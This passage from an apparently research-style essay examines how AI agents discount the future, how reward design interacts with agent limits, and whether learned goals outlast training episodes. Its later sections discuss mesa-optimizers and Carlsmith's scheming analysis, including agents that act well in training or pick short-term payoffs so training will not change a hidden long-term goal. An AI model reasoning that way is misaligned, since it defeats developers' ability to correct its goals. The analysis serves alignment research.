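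However, Dasgupta and Maskin describe a belief that does produce such reversals, so a reversal doesn't prove that an agent has a hyperbolic preference. In their example, a blackbird can wait by a raspberry bush or by a blackberry bush whose fruit is more nourishing but should ripen later. Either fruit might ripen early, and that chance is part of why the blackberries look better at first. As time passes and nothing ripens, the chance of an early meal shrinks. This matters more for the blackberries because they are more valuable, so the bird may switch to the raspberries.

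An agent's design can also cause reversals. In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) object that the best plan under hyperbolic discounting depends on how much time has passed, while the agents of Fedus and colleagues follow a policy that ignores elapsed time. This makes no difference in the path test, which involves only one decision. In simulated option trading and lunar landing, Moghimi and colleagues got higher returns from a policy that keeps track of time.

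### Poor foresight can look like discounting

Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, a paper they first circulated in 2017, model an agent like the third one. It is perfectly patient. When it considers a future reward, it runs a mental simulation that gives a noisy but unbiased signal of the reward's value, and each step of delay adds σ_ε² to the variance of the noise. The agent also knows that rewards of this kind average μ, with variance σ_u². Its best estimate of a reward t steps away is

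μ + D(t) × (signal − μ), where D(t) = 1/(1 + αt) and α = σ_ε²/σ_u².

So α is the noise that one step of delay adds, relative to how much such rewards really differ from one another. If α is large, the signal soon becomes nearly useless, and the agent sensibly relies on the average reward instead. When μ = 0, its estimate of a reward u is, on average, u/(1+αt). The agent therefore acts as if it discounted hyperbolically, even though delay doesn't make rewards less valuable to it.

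For the third agent, let μ = 0, σ_u² = 1 and σ_ε² = 1/69, so that α ≈ 0.0145. At a delay of 69 steps, the noise has a variance of 1, equal to that of the rewards, so the agent gives its signal half weight. The 2 units then look like 1 unit on average, and the agent is equally likely to wait or not. At 20 steps, the 2 units look like 1.55 on average, and the agent takes the single unit about 9% of the time. At 200 steps, they look like 0.51 on average, and the agent takes the single unit about 87% of the time.

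Larger prizes would distinguish this agent from the first two, because it needs about 8.2 units on average to wait 500 steps instead of taking 1 unit, while they need about 152. For poor foresight to produce an exactly exponential curve, the variance of the noise would have to grow exponentially, which Gabaix and Laibson consider a heroic assumption. But a hyperbolic curve would not show that an agent has poor foresight, because an agent unsure of its hazard rate can have exactly the same curve.

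A better sign of poor foresight is that the agent's estimates shrink towards the typical reward, which need not be zero. With μ = 1 and α = 0.1, the agent's average estimate of a reward of 0.5 ten steps away is 0.75. The agent overvalues this reward because it is distant, which an agent that simply discounts would never do.

Another sign is that impatience varies with how well the agent understands the task. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment by Blanchard and Hayden (2015) in which monkeys discounted delayed rewards by about 10% per second in an abstract choice task but very little in a foraging task with similar timing. A general preference for early reward would probably have appeared in both tasks.

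### Whether neglect of the future belongs in the utility function

An agent's utility function describes numerically what it wants. Participants in an early online debate disagreed about whether neglect of the future belongs in that function or results from limited resources. One side used the example of a weak chess program, which looks only a few moves ahead, so it takes pieces offered as sacrifices and seems to prefer short-term gains. With more computing power, it plays for the longer term. On this view, an agent should work out how far ahead to plan from its abilities and the risks it faces, and engineers who write a discount on the future into its utility function will make it inflexible.

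The other side replied that the question of how much an agent cares about the future comes before the question of how it computes, and that a rational agent may simply care less about later events. It added that an agent short of computing power can estimate the whole future more roughly instead of ignoring the later part.

That last point seems right, and the value estimates in the previous section work this way. Limited computation makes an agent neglect later consequences only if the estimate leaves them out or, as in Gabaix and Laibson's model, shrinks them. But the first side's worry about inflexibility is serious for trained agents. If an agent internalizes a discount that its engineers used only because training was noisy, the discount could remain after the noise no longer matters.

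Both sides accepted that some discounting could be terminal. One participant suggested detecting it by working out the discount curve that risk and uncertainty would justify, then treating any departure from that curve as a sign of a terminal preference. This requires knowing the agent's beliefs and predictive ability as well as its choices.

### What an observer can infer from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. The observer needs a model of how the agent turns rewards into choices, including how it discounts future rewards. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a favourable case in which the agent is noisily rational, choosing better actions more often, and the observer's model of it is exactly right. The inferred reward function then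 ranks all policies in the same order as the true one.

Many reward functions fit the behaviour even then, but the differences between them are harmless. They can differ by potential shaping, which assigns any number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. These additions cancel in the discounted sum, except for a term that depends only on the starting state, so the agent's behaviour does not change.

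The cancellation depends on the observer using the agent's γ. Suppose the agent uses 0.99 and the observer assumes 0.98. The observer will then treat reward functions that differ by 0.98Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as interchangeable. For the agent, each move leaves a remainder of −0.01 × Φ(s′), and Φ can be as large as we like. If Φ is 1,000 in some state, the inferred reward function could contain a spurious penalty of 10 units for entering that state. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves in general that a behavioural model that allows potential shaping is not robust to any error in γ, and that a small error in γ does not guarantee a small error in the inferred reward. These are worst cases, and an observer who already knows something about the rewards could probably rule out many of the wrong reward functions.

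When an agent's discounting isn't exponential, it is unclear what counts as its best policy. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) describes an agent that weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1+t). It can buy a gym membership for −1, then exercise for −16, then enjoy a benefit of 30. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, but once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1. Agents with the same rewards and discount function can therefore act differently. A "resolute" agent keeps to its original plan and exercises, a "naive" one buys the membership but doesn't exercise, and a "sophisticated" one foresees that it wouldn't exercise and never buys the membership.

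Skalse and Abate prove that an agent's behaviour under one discount function generally does not reveal enough about its reward to predict its behaviour under another, even with unlimited data. This holds in nearly all environments with episodes of bounded length, if the two functions give different weights to a reward one step away. Their definition of a discount function includes "bounded planning", which gives full weight to rewards up to step n and none to later ones, so they model a limit on planning exactly as they would a preference. Rewards past step n do not affect such an agent's choices, so an observer cannot tell from those choices what it would do if it could plan further.

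If an artificial agent values rewards as intended, a tester can often set the rewards and fit a discount curve directly. Gabaix and Laibson show that this can mislead, using the example of a "confused social scientist" who knows everything about the choices except that the agent is patient and forecasts badly. The scientist fits a discount function and recovers 1/(1+αt), although the agent does not discount. *The anatomy of choice*, which treats decisions as a form of probabilistic inference, also points out that fitting a discount parameter to behaviour cannot distinguish between the beliefs that might have produced it. A tester therefore has to vary something other than the size and timing of rewards.

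### Three tests

The tester can correct the agent's belief, improve its foresight, or offer it a trade that involves neither risk nor forecasting. The table below gives the predictions for the three agents at the start of this section. The middle columns give the delay at which each agent stops waiting for 2 units.

| Source of impatience | After convincing evidence that nothing will end | With four simulations in place of one | 1 unit now or a guaranteed 2 units at step 500 |
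|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, γ = 0.99 | 69 steps | 69 steps | takes 1 now |
| Belief in a 1% risk per step | never stops | 69 steps | waits |
| Poor forecasts, α = 1/69 | about 69 steps | about 276 steps | waits |

**Correcting the belief.** The tester has to lower the risk that the agent perceives. Raising it would not distinguish the three agents, because all of them should discount more when they learn of a new danger. For example, an agent that already discounts by 0.99 and learns of a 1% risk should discount by 0.99², or about 0.98. The evidence must also address the right belief, which might concern the task, the agent's own shutdown or, for a language model, how much room it has left. If the agent doesn't accept the evidence, a false belief will look like a preference. Evidence about the future can also make later rewards easier to predict, which could make the third agent more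 patient too.

A variant of this test measures the belief without changing it. Suppose the agent earns 1 unit per step. It expects 100 units in total if each step has a 1% risk of being the last, and 200 if the risk is 0.5%. The second agent should give up as many as 100 units for protection that halves the risk, as long as it believes the protection works. The other two see no risk and should give up nothing.

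**Improving foresight.** Averaging four independent simulations cuts the variance of the noise, and therefore α, to a quarter. This fails if the simulations share a mistake, such as a faulty model of the environment. Better foresight might also correct the second agent's belief by showing it that the episode does not end. Human studies also have trouble telling better foresight from corrected beliefs. Gabaix and Laibson cite a programme that taught older workers how delaying retirement raises their Social Security payments, after which labour supply rose by four percentage points within a year. The programme may have helped the workers imagine their future income, or it may just have corrected their beliefs about the rules.

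Better foresight does not always make an agent more willing to wait. If rewards in the agent's world are typically worth 1, seeing more clearly that a distant reward is worth 0.5 will make the agent less willing to wait for it. The tester should therefore use late rewards that are better than average.

**Offering a guaranteed trade.** The tester states both amounts, guarantees delivery even if the episode ends, and places the later reward far beyond the apparent horizon. The first agent should refuse 2 units at step 500, because they are worth only about 0.013 to it. The other two should accept. Refusal therefore suggests a preference, but acceptance doesn't show whether the agent's impatience comes from a belief or a limit.

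A refusal could also come from distrust. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* reports that people's estimates of the chance of receiving a delayed reward fall hyperbolically with the delay, and that people whose estimates fall faster also discount more steeply. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that some people don't treat a promised reward as certain. An artificial agent might also doubt that the reward will come, or it might want the reward only if it is still running to receive it.

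A patient agent could also refuse because it has a use for the 1 unit in the meantime. If it can make its holdings grow by 0.2% per step, 1 unit now becomes about 2.7 by step 500, and taking it is the better choice. The tester can prevent this by making both rewards useless until step 500.

Finally, the agent might just have a habit of taking the nearest reward. Raising the later reward to 200 units would test this. An agent that discounts by 0.99 would then wait, because the later reward's discounted value would be 200 × 0.99^500 ≈ 1.3 units. If the agent does wait, that should rule out the habit.

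## Why a limited agent can do better with different goals from its designer's

Except when they take shortcuts, engineers usually give an agent the same reward function that they will judge it by. If the agent is good enough at collecting reward, no other reward function can produce better results. But a limited agent may serve its engineers better with a different one. For example, a chess program that cannot search as far as checkmate may win more games if its designer also rewards it for taking the queen, even though the designer cares only about winning. The program's preference for taking the queen and its limited search then both help explain its behaviour, because the limit is the reason it has the preference.

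### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, treat an agent's reward function as something that an outer process can choose. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, writes the designer's version of this choice as

R* = argmax over R in 𝓡 of E[U(h)], where h ~ M⟨G(R)⟩.

Here R is a reward function the designer could give the agent, and 𝓡 is the set of reward functions the designer is willing to try. G(R) is the agent that learns or plans using R, and M is its environment. When G(R) acts in M, it produces a history h of observations and actions, which can vary by chance. U(h) is the designer's return for that history, calculated from the designer's own reward function, R_O. The expectation E averages U(h) over possible histories, and R* is the reward function in 𝓡 with the highest average.

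The agent pursues a reward function R, and the outer search scores the result using the designer's reward function, R_O. R* is the reward function in the set 𝓡 that leads to the highest score, so if 𝓡 includes R_O, an agent pursuing R* does at least as well as one pursuing R_O. It can do better only if the agent is limited. As Sorg points out, if a designer could build any agent at all, the best one that pursued R_O would already behave as well as possible.

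The discount factor γ belongs to the agent in this framework. Singh and colleagues stress that it does not enter the outer score, which in their experiments is an undiscounted total. Sorg adds a reason to set γ below 1 when an agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead. Without discounting, the agent may be indifferent between eating now and eating at the last step of its plan, so it can keep putting the meal off. A designer who values early and late rewards equally could therefore still want the agent to discount slightly.

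### Experiments with limited agents

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested the idea on a simulated bird that looks for worms in a 3 × 3 grid. Each row is a dead-end corridor, and a worm sits at the far end of one of them. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible.

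The bird learns a map and plans d steps ahead. It sometimes has to look eight steps ahead to reach the worm. With d below 8, there are places from which no plan reaches any reward, so all actions look equally good and the bird moves at random. Sorg and colleagues therefore tried reward functions of the form

R = β_E × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β_c × (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. Repeating an action at once earns nothing from the second term, while repeating it after ten steps earns 0.9β_c. With a positive β_c, the bird prefers what it has not done lately, so it explores systematically until a worm comes within range.

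For each planning depth from 0 to 9, the researchers searched for the best reward weights and then ran the bird for 200,000 steps, averaging over 200 trials. At depth 0 the bird does not plan, so no reward function helps. From depth 8 the designer's reward gives the best possible behaviour. At depths 1 to 7 the tuned reward helped a great deal, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning would.

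Other versions of the task gave the bird unlimited planning depth but a faulty picture of the world. In one, it could see the worm only when standing on it, and it did not remember which corridors it had just checked. With the designer's reward, it kept trying the same empty place and ate about one worm per 116,000 steps, far fewer than a bird that moved at random. With the best reward, which weighted novelty at 0.989 and eating at only 0.147, it ate about one worm every 13 steps.

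In another version, the bird could not tell the two squares of a dark room apart. It kept entering and leaving on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. In a third, a fan blew the bird away from the worm in a way that its model could not represent. In both versions, the best rewards included a large penalty for being in places where the bird's recent predictions had been poor, so it took a longer route around those places.

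| Worms eaten per 1,000 steps | Random moves | Designer's reward | Best reward found | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 6.0 | 0.009 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| Dark room | 4.4 | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Fan | 1.8 | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

The reference agent for the hidden worm task keeps track of where it has looked. For the other tasks, the reference agent is the best agent that takes the longer route.

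The reward tuned for the dark room also worked well with the fan, where it gave 78.2 worms per 1,000 steps. The two tasks have different obstacles but the same kind of bird, which suggests that the search had fitted the reward to the bird's limits more than to one map. Still, Sorg and colleagues built these worlds to expose particular limits and chose reward features to match, so the size of the gains is weak evidence about ordinary tasks.

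They also tried a standard problem in which a two-link robot arm must swing its tip above a line as quickly as possible. The designer's reward was −1 per step. The best reward they found was about −0.1 plus the height of the tip, and it helped at every resolution of the agent's value estimate except the coarsest.

### Fish or bait

Sorg's Fish-or-Bait example shows how changing a limit can reverse which goal is best. An agent lives in a 6 × 6 grid with worms in one corner and fish in another. The designer values a worm at 0.04 and a fish at 1. Eating worms is easy because the agent only has to find them and stay there. For each fish, it has to fetch a worm and carry it around some barriers without eating it. The agent learns by trial and error and takes about 12,000 steps to learn to fish.

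The designer counts only what the agent eats before a cutoff. For cutoffs from 1,000 to 50,000 steps, Sorg searched for the best rewards for eating a worm, eating a fish and eating nothing:

- With fewer than about 12,000 steps, the agent can't learn to fish in time. The best reward function slightly favours worms and gives nothing for fish.
- Between about 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the agent could learn to fish but would not have enough time left to benefit. The best reward function strongly favours worms and makes eating fish very costly, so that the agent does not waste time on them.
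- From 26,000 steps, learning to fish is worthwhile. The best reward function strongly favours fish and makes eating worms very costly, which keeps the agent from eating its bait.

Between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best agent prefers worms to fish, although its designer values a fish 25 times as much as a worm. The designer's reward leads to fishing only when the cutoff is about 40,000 steps or more, even after Sorg adds the most helpful constant to it. The best cutoff for switching to fish also depends on how often the agent moves at random, because a random move can make it eat the worm it is carrying.

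Now suppose the designer tunes the reward for 25,000 steps and then lets the agent run for 50,000. The agent keeps eating worms and earns at most 0.04 × 50,000 = 2,000 units. An agent whose reward is tuned for 26,000 steps catches up with the worm-eater at about step 26,000, when each has about 1,040 units. If this second agent earned nothing in its first 12,000 steps, it averaged about 0.074 units per step after that, and at that rate it would have about 2,800 units by step 50,000. More time to learn would not help the worm-eater, because its reward gives it no incentive to fish. An agent with the designer's reward would learn more slowly at first but should eventually find that fishing is better.

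The outer score in this example has a truncated horizon and ignores everything after step 25,000. The agent always learns with γ = 0.99 and has no information about this cutoff. The search makes the agent averse to fish at every step, rather than indifferent to events after the cutoff. A time limit can therefore shape a value that has nothing to do with time, and a tester who varied only the delay of rewards could miss that value.

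### A planning aid or a goal

The usual remedy for short planning is a leaf evaluation. After planning H steps, the agent adds γ^H L(s_H), where L estimates the value of the final state, as in the truncated calculations described earlier. Chess programs do this when they score the position at the end of each line they search. It seems to be a planning aid and not a goal, but Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, prove that every leaf evaluation has an equivalent reward function:

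R_L(s, a, s′) = R_O(s, a, s′) − L(s) + γL(s′).

This is the potential shaping described in the previous section. When planning stops after H steps, the added rewards sum to the leaf evaluation, γ^H L(s_H), and the usual term for the starting state. The starting-state term is the same for every plan, so both agents rank plans in the same order.

The earlier agent plans three steps ahead with γ = 0.99. With a correct leaf evaluation, it values waiting five steps for 2 units at 1.90 and taking the single unit at 1. With the equivalent reward function and no leaf evaluation, it gets 0 for each step of waiting and 1 − 1.90 = −0.90 for taking the single unit. Waiting is better by 0.90 in both cases. We could say that the agent wants reward and has a good estimate of what comes after its plan, or that it plans only three steps ahead and dislikes taking the single unit. Giving the agent more planning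 steps would not distinguish these descriptions, because the equivalence holds for every H.

Some reward functions, however, have no equivalent leaf evaluation. Suppose two routes lead from the same start to the same final state, and the designer's reward is zero along both. A reward function can penalize one of the routes, but a leaf evaluation must treat them as equal because it depends only on the final state.

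This matters when planning goes wrong before the final state. Sorg and colleagues used small mazes with pits to test planners that sample only some possible futures. General reward functions led to nearly optimal behaviour at every planning depth, while leaf evaluations did worse and became less helpful as planning got deeper. But if a short horizon is the agent's only limit, a correct leaf evaluation fixes the problem completely, so no reward function can improve on it. In the board game Othello, Sorg found that general rewards did better when agents planned 16 moves ahead but not 2, and the best results at 32 moves were statistically indistinguishable.

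### What remains when the limit is gone

If an outer process selects values for a limited learner, the values it selects depend partly on the learner's limits. When a limit later disappears, nothing in the agent changes those values, although their effects may fade.

Potential shaping is the harmless case, because γ^H L(s_H) shrinks towards zero as the planning horizon H grows, so an agent that can plan far enough does what the designer's reward favours. The penalty for poor predictions might also fade, because it depends on the agent's errors. If engineers gave the bird a sensor that could tell apart the two squares of the dark room, its predictions would improve and the room would stop being unpleasant. The aversion to fish doesn't fade with longer planning or better predictions, so it would last until someone ran the search again.

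The planning experiment did not test this directly, because Sorg and colleagues tuned the reward separately for each depth. The designer's reward is already optimal for a bird that plans eight steps ahead, so a bird planning that far with the reward tuned for depth 3 could not do better and might do worse.

A reward function can also compensate for a false belief. In an experiment in Sorg, Singh and Lewis's *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, the bird planned with a fixed map that left out the walls between corridors, and the learning procedure could change only the bird's reward function. Learning took over ten times as long as with a correct map, but the bird eventually reached the best possible performance despite the false map. If someone then corrected the map, the bird might behave worse, because its reward function would still compensate for an error it no longer made. This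 complicates the test of correcting an agent's belief, since the belief and a preference may have developed together.

Singh and colleagues see evolution as an outer search of this kind, with reproductive success in place of the designer's return. In one experiment, an agent can open boxes that contain food, but the food escapes unless the agent eats it on the next step. The agent's fitness is the number of times it eats. In one condition, there is no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent more reward for opening a box than for being in any other hungry state. The agent therefore played with the boxes before any food appeared, and was ready when it did. On this view, animals enjoy play and exploration because these helped their ancestors to reproduce, and, unlike the effects of potential shaping, this enjoyment does not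 fade with learning.

Singh and colleagues cite a similar argument by the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels. An animal that fully understood the world would do best if it wanted as many descendants as possible. Real animals lack that understanding, so evolution does better by making them want food and sex. Sorg adds Samuelson and Swinkels's example of people who still fear a snake after someone tells them it is harmless. People are bad at telling snakes apart, and a mistake can kill them, so a general fear is safer than one that depends on their judgement.

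### Whether this applies to trained networks

All of these artificial agents have an explicit reward function, which the outer search can rewrite without changing the rest of the agent. A neural network trained by gradient descent may not contain such a function. Gradient descent changes all of the network's parameters, and none of them has to represent its goals.

A designer can use gradients to improve the reward function of an agent that plans. The method in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* calculates how a small change in the reward function would alter the agent's plans, then adjusts the reward to increase the designer's return. But Sorg and colleagues also show that without planning, at depth 0, their method becomes an ordinary policy-gradient method, because the agent's score for each action is just the reward for that action. The "reward function" is then a table of action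 preferences, which we could equally call a habit.

They prove that the two descriptions can fit the same behaviour. Let C(o, a) be any table of scores for taking action a after observation o, and let T(o′|o, a) be the agent's estimate of the probability that o′ comes next. An agent that plans without limit assigns exactly the scores in C if its reward function is

R(o, a) = C(o, a) − γ Σ T(o′|o, a) max C(o′, a′),

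where the sum is over o′ and the maximum is over a′. We can therefore describe any habit of this kind as the result of planning for some reward. The difference appears when T changes, because the planner works out new actions while the habit stays the same. So the argument about limit-shaped values applies most directly to a network that does some planning of its own and has a mesa-objective for the outer process to shape. In other networks, training might still produce habits fitted to old limits, but greater planning ability would not make a habit any more effective at reaching a goal.

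Gradient descent can also change the network's abilities. In the bird experiments the limits stayed fixed, so changing the reward was the only way to improve. A network that forecasts distant rewards badly might instead learn to forecast them better. Changing the goal can still be the easier improvement. In the robot-arm task, Sorg and colleagues found that tuning the reward could help more than tuning the resolution of the value estimate. But trained networks seem most likely to develop values shaped by a limit when training cannot remove that limit, as with a fixed memory size or an episode that always ends at the same step.

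## Arguments about the time horizon of learned goals

When every training episode ends at the same step, training scores the agent only on what happens before that step. An agent that scores well might care only about that period, or it might also care about everything afterwards and never have faced a choice that revealed this. Which is more likely depends partly on whether training produces an agent that searches for ways to reach a goal or one that acts on a collection of habits.

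### Optimizers inside trained networks

Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. In training, the learning algorithm is an optimizer that searches over network parameters. If the network it finds also searches, that network is a mesa-optimizer. The paper writes the relationship as

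θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

Here θ denotes the network's parameters and π_θ its policy. O_base is the training objective, such as discounted reward, and O_mesa is the mesa-objective. Training scores the policy with O_base and never compares the two objectives. Two networks with different mesa-objectives therefore get the same score if they act the same way in training, and a discount factor or time limit in O_base need not appear in O_mesa.

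Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer robustly aligned if its objective agrees with the training objective in new situations as well as familiar ones, and pseudo-aligned if the two agree only on the training data. Both terms are defined relative to the training objective, including any shortcuts it contains. An agent that internalized a discount factor γ of 0.8 would therefore count as robustly aligned even if its engineers valued later reward as much as early reward. An agent that cared equally about all future reward might be what the engineers wanted, but it would be pseudo-aligned at best.

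In approximate alignment, the network learns an inexact version of the training objective because it cannot represent that objective perfectly. Suppose episodes end at step 1,000 but the network keeps only a rough count of steps. The weight it gives to reward might then fall gradually between steps 900 and 1,100, so it would undervalue some reward before step 1,000 and still give weight to some after it. Hubinger and colleagues expect larger networks to make fewer errors of this kind, although larger networks may also be more likely to contain a mesa-optimizer.

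In suboptimality alignment, the agent's objective differs from the training objective, but some flaw or limit makes it behave well in training anyway. One of the paper's examples is a cleaning robot that wants as little stuff as possible to exist and wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. It cleans well until it learns that the dirt still exists. In another example, an agent at first knows only a simple strategy, which happens to serve both objectives. After running long enough, it works out a complicated strategy that serves only its own.

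An agent that wants reward forever could act as if it cared only about the current training episode, because it falsely believes that nothing follows the episode or because it cannot plan past it. Such an agent is called suboptimality aligned. If its belief were corrected or its foresight improved, it would start pursuing a long-term goal that training had never tested.

### Coins this episode and coins ever

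In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether AI systems might behave well in training as a way of gaining power later. Such a plan would normally require a beyond-episode goal. In his main example of how one could arise, a developer trains a model to collect gold coins, and the model does not yet have situational awareness, meaning that it does not understand that it is a model in training. It might learn the goal "get gold coins on the episode" or "get gold coins over all time". The second could work just as well in training, because the model does not know that other episodes exist or has few chances to give up coins now for coins later.

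Suppose a plan collects C_in coins during the episode and leads to C_out more afterwards. An agent that maximizes C_in and an agent that maximizes C_in + C_out choose the same plan whenever the plan with the highest C_in also has the highest total. This is always true if C_out is the same for every plan. Because the training reward is C_in, both agents then receive the same reward, and no amount of training on such episodes favours one goal over the other.

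Now suppose that one episode in a hundred also offers a choice between 1 coin immediately and 2 coins after the episode ends. The agent that wants coins in this episode takes the 1, and the agent that wants coins at any time waits for the 2, which training doesn't reward. If each episode contains ten other coins, the first agent averages 10.01 coins per episode and the second averages 10. Training now favours the shorter horizon, but only by 0.1%, a difference that noise in the rewards could easily obscure for a long time.

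Training selects on what an agent does, rather than on what could be inferred from the data. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, in a world with no other way to light the lamp. If the reward depends on the lamp, the ten-second delay shows that the button itself cannot be the source of the reward. But an agent that values pressing the button acts just like one that values light, so training does not favor either. Similarly, a record of training would show that no reward ever arrives after step 1,000, but this does not select against an agent that cares about step 1,001 unless caring about it changes what the agent does earlier.

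Where the episode ends also depends on the training method. Carlsmith defines an episode as the stretch of calendar time whose consequences affect the training updates, which may differ from the length of one task. For example, *No Reset* (2026) describes language-model agents that work through a series of tasks without a fresh start between them. One version of the training rewards the agent only for the current task. Another also rewards it for success on later tasks, which encourages it to leave its files and notes in a useful state. The second version scored higher on all three held-out evaluations. Under that version, concern for the next task is a within-episode goal, so an engineer who assumed that each episode ended with the task would misjudge which time horizon the training had rewarded.

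The coin example shows that a long-term goal is compatible with short episodes, but not that such a goal is likely, since the short-term goal fits the same evidence equally well. Judging how likely it is requires arguments about which goals networks tend to learn when the reward is consistent with both.

### Why a goal might outlast the episode

Carlsmith's basic reason is that goals do not have time limits by default. A model that has five minutes for each math problem may learn to want the problem solved, and the time limit does not imply that it stops wanting this after five minutes. *Non-myopia stories*, an online essay that collects such arguments, argues from simplicity. It gives the example of an AI that gets a reward each evening for the stamps it collected that day. Training may favour simpler goals, and "maximize stamps indefinitely" is simpler than "maximize stamps up until 11:59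 pm today".

This argument seems plausible for goals about states of the world, but many goals are about something else. Carlsmith notes that a model might want its reply to be honest without caring about the reply's consequences. Such a goal is confined to the episode even though it includes no time limit. A goal that is short to write in English may also be complicated for a network to represent, and vice versa. For example, a game-playing network that sees a countdown at every step might easily represent "before the clock runs out" as part of its goal.

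Another reason is that an episode, in Carlsmith's sense, covers a period of calendar time, while a model may more naturally track time by counting simulated steps, tokens or its own computations. These counts need not match calendar time, since training can pause and resume, a simulation can run at different speeds, and a user can wait a week before replying.

Suppose a model learns to finish each task within 100 clicks, and in training 100 clicks take about ten minutes. In deployment, the model has to wait a day for a person's approval after each click. If it cares about whatever happens within its 100 clicks, it now cares about the next three months. Carlsmith thinks that uncertainty about model time makes beyond-episode goals more likely, because a goal stays within the episode only if it stays within the right amount of calendar time. That is probably right on balance, though the mismatch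 can also shorten a horizon. If the same model ran ten times faster than in training, its 100 clicks would take one minute.

A longer horizon could also appear late in training. A model might begin with a mix of impulses and rules of thumb that favour collecting coins, then reflect on them and conclude that what it really wants is coins over all time. Some people have come to care about the very distant future in roughly this way, by thinking about ethics. Carlsmith gives the comparison little weight as a forecast, because many people do difficult work without ever reflecting like this, and those who do reflect often still choose short-term goals.

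The other routes in *Non-myopia stories* differ in whether they change what the agent wants for its own sake:

- A language model can imitate a person who has long-term plans. The plans might last only as long as the imitation.
- A reward can depend on someone's forecast. Suppose a programmer scores each new software feature by guessing how many users it will attract. To score well, the agent may learn to predict user growth and choose features accordingly. It could come to value the growth itself, or it could want only the programmer's approval.
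- Someone can offer the stamp collector stamps today if it makes sure that they get paid tomorrow. The agent then plans for tomorrow, but purely as a means to stamps today.
- A process outside the training run can select between whole agents by their results over many episodes, as in the outer search over reward functions in the previous section. The essay reports that Krueger and colleagues found that adding an outer loop of this kind sometimes made agents act for the sake of later episodes. One of their agents, which learned estimates of the value of each action, did so without any outer loop.

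The essay's most worrying route to a longer horizon starts from a goal that is wrong in some other way. Suppose the stamp collector wants only blue stamps and understands its training. While it cares only about today, it passes up other stamps and earns less reward. If it cared about blue stamps forever, it might collect every colour for now so that training would not change its goal. This would raise its reward today, so training could favour the longer horizon.

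Carlsmith doubts that gradient descent could easily make this change. Gradient descent moves in small steps toward whatever immediately improves the reward, and a slightly longer horizon might not improve it if the agent still could not expect to keep its goal for that long. By analogy, Carlsmith asks whether any tiny change to the synapses of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future would make him devote himself to the distant future instead. But Carlsmith does not rule this out, because networks have enormously many parameters and intuitions about what small steps can reach are unreliable.

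Developers may also want a model to care about what happens after the episode. Carlsmith points out that a company may train a model to be harmless using short conversations, yet it expects the model to refuse to help with a bomb, even one that would not go off for a decade. A model that learned to care only about harm within the span of a training conversation would have learned the wrong thing.

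### Why training might keep a goal within the episode

Training puts no direct pressure on an agent to care about later consequences, and it penalizes that concern whenever the concern reduces reward. Carlsmith imagines the math model spending its five minutes on a passionate letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century. Even if the letter makes an eventual solution more likely, the model gets no reward for writing it, and training makes such letters less common.

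The penalty does not require an explicit trade, because any effort the agent spends on later consequences is unavailable for the current task. A similar pressure might act on reasoning that has no effect in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* compares an agent that simply wants to do well in training with one that does well only because this serves a long-term goal. The second agent must also reason about whether doing well is still the best strategy. If the answer is always yes in training, this extra reasoning is never useful, and training may gradually remove it. This argument assumes that training removes unused reasoning, which it might do slowly or not at all if the reasoning takes very little computation.

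A developer can strengthen the pressure against waiting by adding choices like the one between 1 coin now and 2 coins after the episode, and training the agent to take the coin now. In the example above, offering this choice in every episode instead of one in a hundred would raise the average loss from waiting from 0.01 coins to 1 coin. Carlsmith considers this a reason for optimism about goals that extend past the episode and form before the model has situational awareness. He leaves open whether the added choices would be varied enough to remove such goals reliably.

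These trades might also teach the agent something narrower than the developer intends. The agent could learn never to wait for coins when offered a choice between two amounts, but still plant a tree that will bear coins next year. To rule this out, the developer would need trades that look quite different from one another and have only the episode boundary in common.

The method is less reliable once a model understands its training. An agent that wants coins forever might realize that training would change its goal if it waited for the 2 coins, and take the 1 coin to prevent this. It would then make the same choice as an agent that cares only about the episode.

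Some recent language models already reason about the effects of training. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes cases in which GLM-5.3 considered, unprompted, that a bad action now might make similar actions more likely later. The test environments did not mention training or future models. The model appeared to think that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted, but the same reasoning would let a model hide a goal its developers did not want. These cases also suggest that the period before situational awareness may be short for language models, or may end before reinforcement learning begins, because they learn about AI training from their training text.

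If trades across the boundary work, a developer who uses them is deliberately making the shortcut part of the agent's values. A developer who shortened episodes only to save computation, and who wants the agent to look after a factory for years, should not use them.

### Habits without a horizon

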